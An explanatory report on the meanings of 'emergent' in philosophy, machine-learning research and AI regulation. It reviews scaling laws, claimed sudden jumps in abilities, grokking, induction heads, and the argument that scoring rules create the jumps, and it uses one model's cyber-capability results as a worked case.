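# What "emergent" means in machine learning research and in AI regulation

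## One word, five meanings

Since the nineteenth century, philosophers and natural scientists have used "emergence" to mean the appearance of properties in a system that its parts do not have on their own. In the early 2020s, researchers studying large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, began using the word more narrowly for abilities that smaller models lack and that appear suddenly in larger ones. Lawmakers and standards bodies also use "emergent" and "emerging", usually without defining them, for risks that are new or for behaviour that nobody specified. A company that has to watch for emergent risks therefore has quite different work to do depending on which meaning applies.

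### How developers train and test a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in a piece of text and gives a probability for every word (strictly, every token, which may be a fragment of a word) that could come next. What it computes depends on its parameters, billions or trillions of adjustable numbers that start out random. During training, a program feeds text to the model, compares the probabilities with the word that follows, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that word more likely. Backpropagation is the procedure for calculating these adjustments. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that trained models learn facts such as "apples grow on trees" without anyone typing them in.

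Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. To calculate it, researchers usually take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, then average over the text. A word given a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a word given one in a hundred adds 4.6.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A scaling law is a fitted relation between resources such as training compute and a model's performance. Its simplest form is L = a·C^(−b), where L is loss, C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to models they have already trained. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would multiply the loss by about 0.89, whatever the starting point. Loss has followed such curves smoothly enough that a developer can estimate a large model's loss from a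 series of small models.

But a loss figure does not show whether a model can add numbers or break into a computer. To test such abilities, researchers use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, and a metric, which is the rule for turning the model's answers into a score. The choice of metric can greatly affect how capable a model appears. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes two benchmarks on which models must turn known software flaws into working attacks. ExploitGym gives 1 point if the model gets its own code to run on the target and 0 if it does not. ExploitBench counts how many of 16 capabilities the model gains along the way. A model that gains most of these capabilities but fails to run its own code on the target would therefore score 0 on ExploitGym but fairly well on ExploitBench.

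### Wholes that are hard to predict from their parts

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* credits the Victorian writer G. H. Lewes with coining the term in 1875, while *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the AI literature, dates it to 1877. Most modern discussions start with the physicist Anderson (1972). In *More Is Different*, he accepted that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could reconstruct the world from those laws. For example, physicists had all the laws they needed to explain superconductivity some 30 years before they explained it.

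His simplest example is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a small pyramid, and its nitrogen atom slips through the base and turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. Nobody has observed phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, flipping at a measurable rate, and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never flips. The same laws govern all of these molecules, but in sugar, left- or right-handedness has become a lasting property that chemists must describe in its own terms.

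Nothing in that series happens abruptly. Anderson also discussed sudden cases, the phase transitions in which matter changes state, but the old sense of the word does not depend on them. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review across the sciences, takes novelty as the defining feature, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. Other writers have added unpredictability and discontinuity, but McKenzie finds that nobody has shown either to be necessary or sufficient.

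The philosopher Mark Bedau gave a stricter definition in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulating the system. He illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. A dead cell comes alive when exactly three of its eight neighbours are live, and a live cell survives only with two or three live neighbours. One starting pattern of five live cells keeps producing new patterns for 1,103 steps and then settles down. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find that out is to run it. Bedau granted that his definition covers a huge number of things, many of them dull, and called emergence "the rule rather than the exception".

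Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, reserves the term "strong emergence" for facts about a whole that nobody could deduce from facts about its parts, even in principle. He thinks consciousness is the one clear case. Bedau found the idea "uncomfortably like magic" and saw no thriving research programme behind it. Strong emergence hardly applies to language models, since a computer calculates every output from the parameters and the input. CSET likewise holds that it does not apply to deep learning.

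Chalmers and Bedau also differ over weak emergence, and this difference does carry over to AI. Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the low-level rules, so whether it counts depends partly on the observer. Bedau calls it weakly emergent when no shortcut can replace simulating the system, whatever anyone expected. People arguing about whether an AI ability "emerged" often switch between these meanings, treating emergence sometimes as a fact about what the developers failed to foresee and sometimes as a fact about the model.

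### Why the old sense covers everything a network learns

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield proposed that memory could arise as a collective property of many simple connected units. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) treats his work as a forerunner of today's debate. Developers choose a neural network's structure and training algorithm, but training sets its parameters, and they learn what the network can do by trying it out. CSET concludes that every ability a network acquires is emergent in the complex-systems sense.

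Bedau's definition fits fairly well too. Nobody has a general method for predicting a model's abilities from its training program and data, so developers train the model and see what it can do. Scaling laws are a partial exception because they can predict a model's loss before training. Much of the current dispute among researchers is about whether particular abilities can be predicted in a similar way.

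Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, accept that the philosophers' sense of "emergent" applies to language models, and add that it applies equally to a simple network that sorts text by sentiment. A description that fits every ability of every network is little help in identifying the abilities that need attention.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, prefer a stricter definition. They would hardly call a behaviour emergent if extensive training had in effect programmed it into the network. They ask for evidence that a simpler description of the network's internals can predict the behaviour without reference to individual parameters. One candidate is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. However,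 they consider the evidence that the network relies on this representation weak.

This is probably the better definition for science, but a regulator could not apply it today because, as Berti and colleagues note, researchers have not yet run such a test on most of the 137 abilities that the best-known catalogue lists as emergent.

### The five meanings

Rogers and Luccioni found at least four uses of "emergent" among language-model researchers. Some mean a property the model was not explicitly trained for. Others mean nearly the opposite, a property it learned from its training data, which Rogers and Luccioni would call "learned". In an influential 2022 paper, Jason Wei and colleagues meant an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack. A fourth use adds that the change must be sharp and unpredictable. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the sharpness may come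 from the metric. The word also has an everyday sense outside research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) uses it in its review, written for governments, of AI's "emerging risks".

If one sorts these uses by the observation that would settle whether the word applies, five meanings remain.

| Meaning | Definition | Who uses it | What would show that it applies |
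|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence as a jump | An ability absent in smaller models that appears abruptly in larger ones | Wei and colleagues; most of the papers that Berti and colleagues survey | Scores near chance over several model sizes, then a steep rise that persists with closely spaced sizes and partial credit |
| Emergence as a measurement effect | An apparent jump produced by an all-or-nothing score or too small a test, while the model improves gradually | Schaeffer and colleagues; other critics of claimed jumps | The jump flattens when researchers give partial credit or add tasks |
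| Emergence as a failed forecast | An ability or level of performance that was not predicted beforehand, whether it came suddenly or gradually | Researchers and policy analysts concerned with surprise | A forecast on record before the test, and a result outside its margin of error |
| Emergence as undesigned behaviour | Behaviour that nobody specified or trained for, arising from training or from interaction between parts | Developers describing what a finished model turned out to do | The behaviour occurs, and the training goals and data contain nothing aimed at it |
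| Emergent as newly arisen | Recently appeared or recently noticed | Governments, official reports, the press | Dated records that show the risk now and not before |

Writers often use two of these meanings at once. In a much-quoted 2021 report, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues described the ability of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to pick up a task from a few examples as something neither trained for nor anticipated. Their description combines undesigned behaviour with a failed forecast, though either could be true without the other.

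### One model under all five

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws and at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of those flaws. Finding flaws and writing exploits are separate skills, and the evidence differs for each.

The case for a jump is good for exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own technical account, compares the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. However, successive releases differ in more than size, so a jump between them is weaker evidence than a jump in a series of models that differ only in scale.

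The evidence is less clear for finding flaws. Epoch AI counted serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 organisations and found them 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

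Some of the apparent jump in capability comes from scoring. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. On average, it completed 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6, according to the news site The Decoder. The completion rate therefore rose from zero to 30%, while the average share of steps completed rose from half to about two thirds. Scoring does not explain the whole jump, because Epoch AI's combined index includes several partial-credit tests and still puts the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

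AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of cyber tasks, in human working time, that models complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Strictly, this was not a failed forecast, because AISI cautions that its fitted curve is not a prediction. It is also hard to tell how far the models exceeded the trends, because the test had only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

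Carlini and colleagues use "emerged" to describe undesigned behaviour. They state that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for these skills, which came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This is the developer's own account, which outsiders could not check without the training records. The claim is also modest, because Anthropic may well not have aimed at exploits, but the training data probably included some material on how people write them. The team has a good argument against plain memorisation, because some of the flaws the model found were previously unknown and so could not have been in the data.

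The everyday sense applied before Anthropic announced the model. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for the February 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, already listed AI systems that discover flaws for criminals to exploit. The risk would have been "emerging" in this sense even if capabilities had improved smoothly and every forecast had been right.

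### Kinds of regulatory text, and whom they bind

How much an undefined word matters depends partly on the kind of text it appears in. A law binds everyone within its scope, and authorities can penalise those who break it. The main example in this report is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. If a law leaves "emergent" undefined, regulators and eventually courts decide what the word covers.

A code of practice spells out how to meet duties that a law states in general terms. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary. A company that signs can use it to show compliance with the EU AI Act, while one that declines has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. A voluntary standard or framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, creates no legal duty by itself. Organisations adopt it because they find it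 useful, or because a customer's contract or another law requires or rewards its use. Until a contract or law does so, they can largely interpret its terms as they choose.

EU law also divides duties by role. A provider develops an AI model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity. Anthropic is the provider of its Claude models, and a bank that uses a Claude-based product to check its own code is a deployer. A software firm that builds a product on someone else's model and sells it under its own name is the provider of that product. A model's provider has the training records and smaller versions needed to test for a jump, but a deployer usually has neither.

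## Emergence as a sudden jump with scale

Most claims that AI abilities appear suddenly go back to one survey, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. The definition doesn't require the change to be quick. An ability could qualify even if performance rose gradually from chance over a thousandfold increase in model size.

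In discussing its definition of emergence, "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" describes scores that stay near chance up to a critical scale and then rise well above chance, a sudden change it calls a phase transition. It also infers that emergent abilities are unpredictable, because if small models lack an ability, extending the curve of their scores will not reveal it. That is true of the score in question, but a different measure of the same small models might have shown progress, and the dispute over scoring starts from that possibility.

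Later writers have made suddenness part of the definition. Berti and colleagues describe emergent abilities as ones that "appear abruptly", and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still defines them as capabilities that "appear suddenly" past a threshold, although it then reports the objections. Hardly anyone disputes that large models can do things small ones cannot, but showing that an ability appears abruptly also requires knowing how performance changes at the scales in between.

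### The 2022 evidence

Wei and colleagues gathered published results instead of training new models. The results came mainly from five model families: GPT-3 from OpenAI, LaMDA and PaLM from Google, and Gopher and Chinchilla from DeepMind. Models within a family are built and trained in broadly similar ways and differ mainly in scale.

Many of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples followed by a new question, and the model's parameters stay fixed. Several tasks came from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 benchmarks. These tasks included arithmetic, unscrambling the letters of a word and answering questions in Persian. The table gives the scale at which some of the surveyed abilities first appeared.

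| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after extra training on intermediate steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions (26 topics) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
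| MMLU (30 topics) | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

On the BIG-bench arithmetic test, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA models' scores did not rise sharply until 68 billion parameters, with about five times the compute.

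On the Word in Context benchmark, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected that the network's design or its training objective was the cause. PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times the compute. The developers' explanation was reasonable but wrong, and scale alone was enough to raise performance above chance.

But PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train and its 540-billion-parameter model about 2.5 × 10²⁴, with no model in between. The ability could have grown steadily across that gap and the plot would look the same. Much of the apparent suddenness in these curves depends on how few models the companies trained.

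The scale at which an ability emerges also changes over time. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model beat chance where larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models had failed, perhaps because of better training data. Within a few years, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model outscored the largest GPT-3 model on MMLU with less compute. Wei and colleagues expected such changes and did not claim that any ability needs a particular scale.

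### Size, training time and loss

The Gopher and Chinchilla rows show that where the jump appears depends on the horizontal axis. Both models did well on MMLU after about 5 × 10²³ operations, but Chinchilla has only a quarter of Gopher's parameters. They therefore pass the threshold at the same point on a plot against compute but at different points on a plot against parameters.

Researchers use three axes, which are easy to confuse. Model size is the number of parameters, compared across finished models. Training time is the number of steps or tokens one model has processed, compared across saved snapshots of it (checkpoints). The third axis is loss, and a small model trained for a long time can reach the same loss as a larger one trained briefly. Training compute combines size and time, since it is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens.

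Wei and colleagues also plotted MMLU scores against perplexity, the exponential of loss. The curves looked much like those for compute because loss and compute were closely correlated in the Gopher and Chinchilla models. Wei and colleagues warned that this correlation might not last. Better evidence for abrupt change has since come from studies of training time and loss, where researchers can take many closely spaced measurements.

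### Sudden changes while a model trains

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks built in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues analysed 34 transformers throughout training to find out how the models learn to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022).

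Their candidate was the induction head, which predicts that if B came after A earlier in the text, B will follow the next time A appears. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to form one. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, for example, models that have formed these heads predict the end of the name "Dursley" much better when it recurs. But they do worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

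They measured this kind of learning by subtracting a model's average loss on the 500th token of a text from its average loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. Because loss is a logarithm, a difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. At 0.15, the ratio is under 1.2. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump.

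An all-or-nothing score cannot explain this change, because a difference in loss varies continuously. There is also good causal evidence in small models. When the researchers altered the design so that a single layer could carry out the rule, one-layer models showed the rise too. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the effect. For large models, the evidence is correlational and rests on as few as 15 checkpoints. The change was also abrupt only relative to the full training run. The window took up only 1–2% of that run in a large model, but it contained as many tokens as all the training before it.

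An abrupt change can also come long after a model seems to have finished learning. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of all possible equations in division modulo 97, arithmetic in which whole numbers wrap around after 96. The model got nearly all of those equations right within 1,000 training steps. It barely generalised to the other half until step 100,000, and neared a perfect score on them only around step 1,000,000. The researchers called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

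They chose the settings for that run to show how late generalisation can begin. They left out weight decay, a common technique that pushes parameters towards zero and, on these tasks, greatly helps a network to generalise. With larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen equations tended to rise together. The logarithmic time axis also makes the change look more sudden, because it compresses the steps between 100,000 and 1,000,000, which make up nine tenths of the run.

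In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113 on 30% of all possible pairs of numbers. Accuracy on the remaining pairs jumped to nearly 100% after around 10,000 passes through the training data.

The finished network adds numbers by rotation. It represents a number a by the angle 2πka/113, for five whole-number frequencies k, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. Its score for a possible answer c depends on cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is largest when c is correct. Knowing this, the researchers measured how much of the mechanism was in place at different points in training. They computed the loss with only the five frequencies left in, and again with those five removed. Both measures changed continuously before the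 jump. The network first memorised its examples, then built the rotation mechanism, and finally lost the memorised answers under weight decay, which is when the jump occurred.

The jump in performance was real even when measured by loss on unseen pairs, which had stayed high until then. The mechanism behind it, however, grew gradually. The researchers could work out how to measure that growth only after analyzing the internal workings of a fully trained network, so someone watching the first such training run would not have known what to look for as advance warning of the jump.

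The evidence for sudden jumps is weaker for ordinary text. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare one character at a time, and repeated the run five times. Between roughly the 230th and 250th passes through the data, the average length of the model's correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The variety of misspelled words peaked at about the same time, then fell sharply. The loss curves showed neither change.

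Hong and Hong argue that several measures moving together rule out an effect of scoring. This is not convincing, because all the measures depend on sorting words into correct and incorrect, and one wrong letter makes a word incorrect. By default the model also always wrote its most probable next character, so a small shift in probabilities could abruptly change what it wrote. One would then expect a smooth loss curve alongside a sudden change in output. The study covers one design and one small body of text, and Hong and Hong acknowledge that larger models remain untested.

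### Ability below a certain loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plotted ability against loss instead of size. The team trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Three of the models were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, with a checkpoint about every 43 billion. The plots therefore have many closely spaced points, without the wide gaps of the 2022 plots.

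Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size or the length of their training. On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems), scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb.

To see whether the scoring method caused the jump, they rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two measures that give partial credit. One was the probability the model gave to the correct option. The other was the Brier score, the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. With four options, a model that gives each a probability of one quarter gets 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The Brier score improved before the threshold but did not beat 0.75 until loss fell to about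 2.2. They did not repeat this check on the word problems.

This is good evidence for a threshold but weaker evidence for a jump, because scores climbed gradually once loss fell below 2.2. Under the definition Du and colleagues propose, an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it, regardless of how fast it improves.

It is also uncertain what the models learned at the threshold. Some of the sudden improvement on MMLU may come from learning how to answer a multiple-choice question rather than from gaining knowledge. But scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start, which counts against this explanation. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU is simply harder.

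A loss of 2.2 is meaningful only within their experiment, because loss depends on the training text and on how a developer divides it into tokens. Another company's model with the same loss could be much better or much worse.

### Identical recipes, different results

The result of a training run depends on its random seed as well as its recipe, though all of these studies treat the recipe as the only factor. The seed is a number that sets the starting parameters and often the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers many times, changing only the seed.

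In their main experiment, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add numbers of 40 digits. The experiment used 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that mostly failed, with few in between. As models grew, the share of runs scoring above 20% rose gradually, even where the most common score jumped.

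A plot with one run per size can therefore show a jump even if the underlying odds rise gradually. Suppose models of three successive sizes have a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of learning a skill, and a developer trains one model of each size. There is a 64% chance that the results will show a single clean jump from failure to success, and the jump is equally likely to come at the second size or the third.

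The runs still fell into groups when Zhao and colleagues gave partial credit, scoring each sum by the loss on its worst-predicted digit, which can vary continuously. There was also a real minimum size, since models with one layer never learned to extend their addition to longer numbers, however wide they were. Successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers in one series of models and at two attention heads per layer in another, but most runs succeeded only at larger sizes.

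They also looked for the effect in Qwen2.5, a family of published language models. Training such models from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they scrambled the top of a model, trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, and repeated this with 80 seeds. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it did not produce valid answers, and the other scored 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored about 25% or more on the same mixture.

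The split in the smaller model also appeared in its loss on MMLU questions and was unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). However, guessing alone would score 25%. The successful runs had mainly relearned how to give a valid answer, and only those above 25% had also recovered some knowledge. Scrambling and retraining a finished model is also only a rough substitute for training one from scratch. The addition experiment is cleaner but uses tiny models.

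### Whether a jump on one axis implies a jump on another

A threshold in loss does imply a threshold in size, provided that training data stay fixed and loss follows a scaling law. Du and colleagues write the law as L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. If an ability needs a loss below η, then setting L equal to η and solving for N gives the smallest model that has it:

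N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Because of the exponent, a small error in the loss threshold could cause a large error in the predicted model size. If α were 0.1, for example, reducing the gap between η and L∞ by a tenth would nearly triple the number of parameters needed.

An ability that appears suddenly during training need not appear suddenly as models get larger. If developers train every model well past the point of change, all the finished models will have the ability. A jump with size appears only if training ends before the change in smaller models and after it in larger ones. Induction heads form so early that models of very different sizes all finish with a difference of about 0.4. The only jump with size is between one layer and two, because a one-layer design cannot normally carry out the rule.

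A jump with model size does not imply a sudden change during training. A small network may lack the capacity for a task that a larger one learns gradually. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) suggests that loss helps to resolve the dispute, because one can understand emergent abilities as phase transitions during training. That fits induction heads well but fits the results of Du and colleagues less well, because their scores climb gradually after the threshold.

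Loss may not determine a model's abilities, either. Zhao and colleagues found that training loss across seeds followed a smooth distribution with a single peak, while loss on MMLU questions fell into separate groups. Two models could therefore have similar training loss but different abilities. Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss had similar abilities, but they compared models of different sizes and training lengths, not repeated runs of one recipe. Both results can hold if seeds matter mainly near the threshold or when relevant training data are scarce.

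### Whether small models are a guide to large ones

The findings on induction heads generalize best from small models to large ones. Olsson and colleagues saw the same change at about the same point in training across a wide range of model sizes, and much of what they measured varied smoothly with size. But they did not run experiments that removed induction heads from full-scale models, so they could not show that these heads account for most in-context learning in those models.

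Grokking is harder to extend. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports the effect on images of digits, film reviews and molecules, but it was weaker than in arithmetic and needed a slightly unusual set-up. Grokking networks also go over a small dataset thousands of times and memorise it, whereas large language models usually have far more text than they can fit closely. Du and colleagues suggest that grokking might still happen if a model has already fitted one pattern in its data, such as addition, while the rest of the text remains far from learned.

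A smooth overall loss curve would not rule out sudden jumps in individual skills. Olsson and colleagues point out that the curve averages over so many tokens that learning arithmetic would barely change it. Averaging could also hide jumps in a broad benchmark if its topics improved at different times. Sudden changes may therefore be more common in narrow skills than in the headline scores that developers usually report.

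It is unclear whether large models trained from scratch split into successes and failures as small ones do. Zhao and colleagues note that scaling studies usually plot one training run per size, and that repeating large runs is too expensive. A jump in such a plot may mean that the ability requires a model of that size, or only that the run had a favorable random seed.

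## Emergence as an effect of how ability is scored

A model's score can jump even when its ability improves steadily. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that this explains many of the jumps in the 2022 survey. They attributed these jumps mainly to scores that give no credit for partly correct answers, then to tests with too few questions, and finally to plots with too few large models.

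Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that loss improved across small models while accuracy stayed near chance. But they considered harsh scoring "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model makes a single choice and there are no steps to compound. Schaeffer and colleagues turned the suspicion about scoring into a simple mathematical model and tested it.

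### Why steady progress can look sudden

Suppose a correct answer is L tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p. If errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. Exact match gives 1 point for a perfect answer and 0 otherwise, so the model's average score is also about p^L. Token edit distance instead counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. Its average is about L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. For a ten-token answer, the two scores compare as follows.

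| Chance that each token is right (p) | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match accuracy (p^10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three of the five errors but adds only about 11 percentage points of accuracy. Going from 0.80 to 0.99 adds about 80 points, though it removes fewer than two more errors.

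The same thing happens when loss follows a scaling law. The loss on a token is −ln p, so exact-match accuracy on an answer of L tokens is e^(−L × loss). Suppose the smallest model in a series has a loss of 0.69 per token, and every tenfold increase in size halves it. Accuracy on ten-token answers would then be 0.1%, 3%, 18%, 42% and 65%, a curve that is steep but not vertical. If the developer had trained only the first and fourth of these models, the plot would show a jump from 0.1% to 42%.

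Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. When a model adds numbers, for example, one wrong carry can make several digits wrong. With p = 0.90 and ten tokens, the share of perfect answers could be 0, if every answer contains exactly one error, or 90%, if all the errors fall in a tenth of the answers. The formula is therefore an approximation that needs checking against real outputs.

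Exact match makes small models' success rates so low that a short test can miss their successes. A model that gets half its tokens right has a true success rate of about 0.1% on ten-token answers. The chance that it fails every item on a 100-item test is 0.999^100, or about 90%. A researcher would usually record zero and might conclude that the model lacks the ability. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the researcher would need about 3,000 items.

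Multiple-choice tests need a different argument, since the answer is a single choice. The usual grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. If that probability rises from 0.24 to 0.26 while the closest rival's falls from 0.26 to 0.24, the grade goes from 0 to 1. However, a benchmark averages over many questions, so its score will jump only if many of these grades change at about the same model size. The argument that scoring causes jumps on these tests therefore depends more on the data than on the mathematics.

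### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested arithmetic on the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to outside users, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. As model size increased, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped under exact match, but the same outputs improved steadily under token edit distance. With more test questions, all four models scored above chance even under exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

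This is good evidence that the score matters, because the outputs stayed the same and only the scoring changed. It is weaker evidence that the models improved smoothly, because it covers only four model sizes, and there is no data in the 26-fold gap between the last two. GPT-3's published jump on the BIG-bench arithmetic test occurred at 13 billion parameters, which is inside that gap.

The second analysis covered published results on BIG-bench. Jumps that come from the models should appear for particular tasks and model families under any reasonable metric, while jumps that come from scoring should cluster under a few metrics. To find candidate jumps, the team used an existing "emergence score", which divides the total change in performance by the typical change from one model size to the next. For example, performance scores of 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60 at successive model sizes give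 an emergence score of 4, while 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.60 give 60.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports high emergence scores under at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics. Because the score only suggests a jump, the paper also examines a list of jumps that Jason Wei labelled by hand. Those jumps appeared under four metrics, and more than 92% of them under just two, exact match and the multiple-choice grade.

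The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics. If most tasks use them, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. Zhao and colleagues later cited the result, wrongly, as showing that 8% of the tasks with the sharpest jumps remain emergent. The remaining jumps appeared under two other metrics, which doesn't show that they would survive a fairer score.

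A more direct check used Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were public. The team took tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped under the multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warned that some jumps may be flukes, because researchers could examine so many combinations of task, metric and model family. They put the number at about a million, although their own figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families multiply to 88,000. If random noise produced a convincing jump once in every 10,000 combinations, 88,000 combinations would still contain about nine false jumps.

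Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. One experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then invented a score that counted only the images whose error fell below a fixed cutoff, and for some cutoffs an ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly. They got similar results by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly, both with transformers that classified handwritten characters and with an older kind of network that read handwritten digits.

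The image experiments show that scoring can create a jump where none was visible, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. The arithmetic and LaMDA results are more direct evidence on that question, but they cover only a few tasks and two model families. Outside researchers had no access to PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla.

Schaeffer and colleagues write that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but they don't claim that large language models cannot have emergent abilities. They also treat grokking as a separate subject, so the sudden changes that researchers have found during training don't contradict their argument.

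### Whether partial credit measures what matters

The best-known replies are in Wei's 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Wei accepts that some jumps become gradual when scoring gives partial credit, but denies that this makes them unimportant. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit does little to show whether the model can add, and any rule for doing so would be arbitrary.

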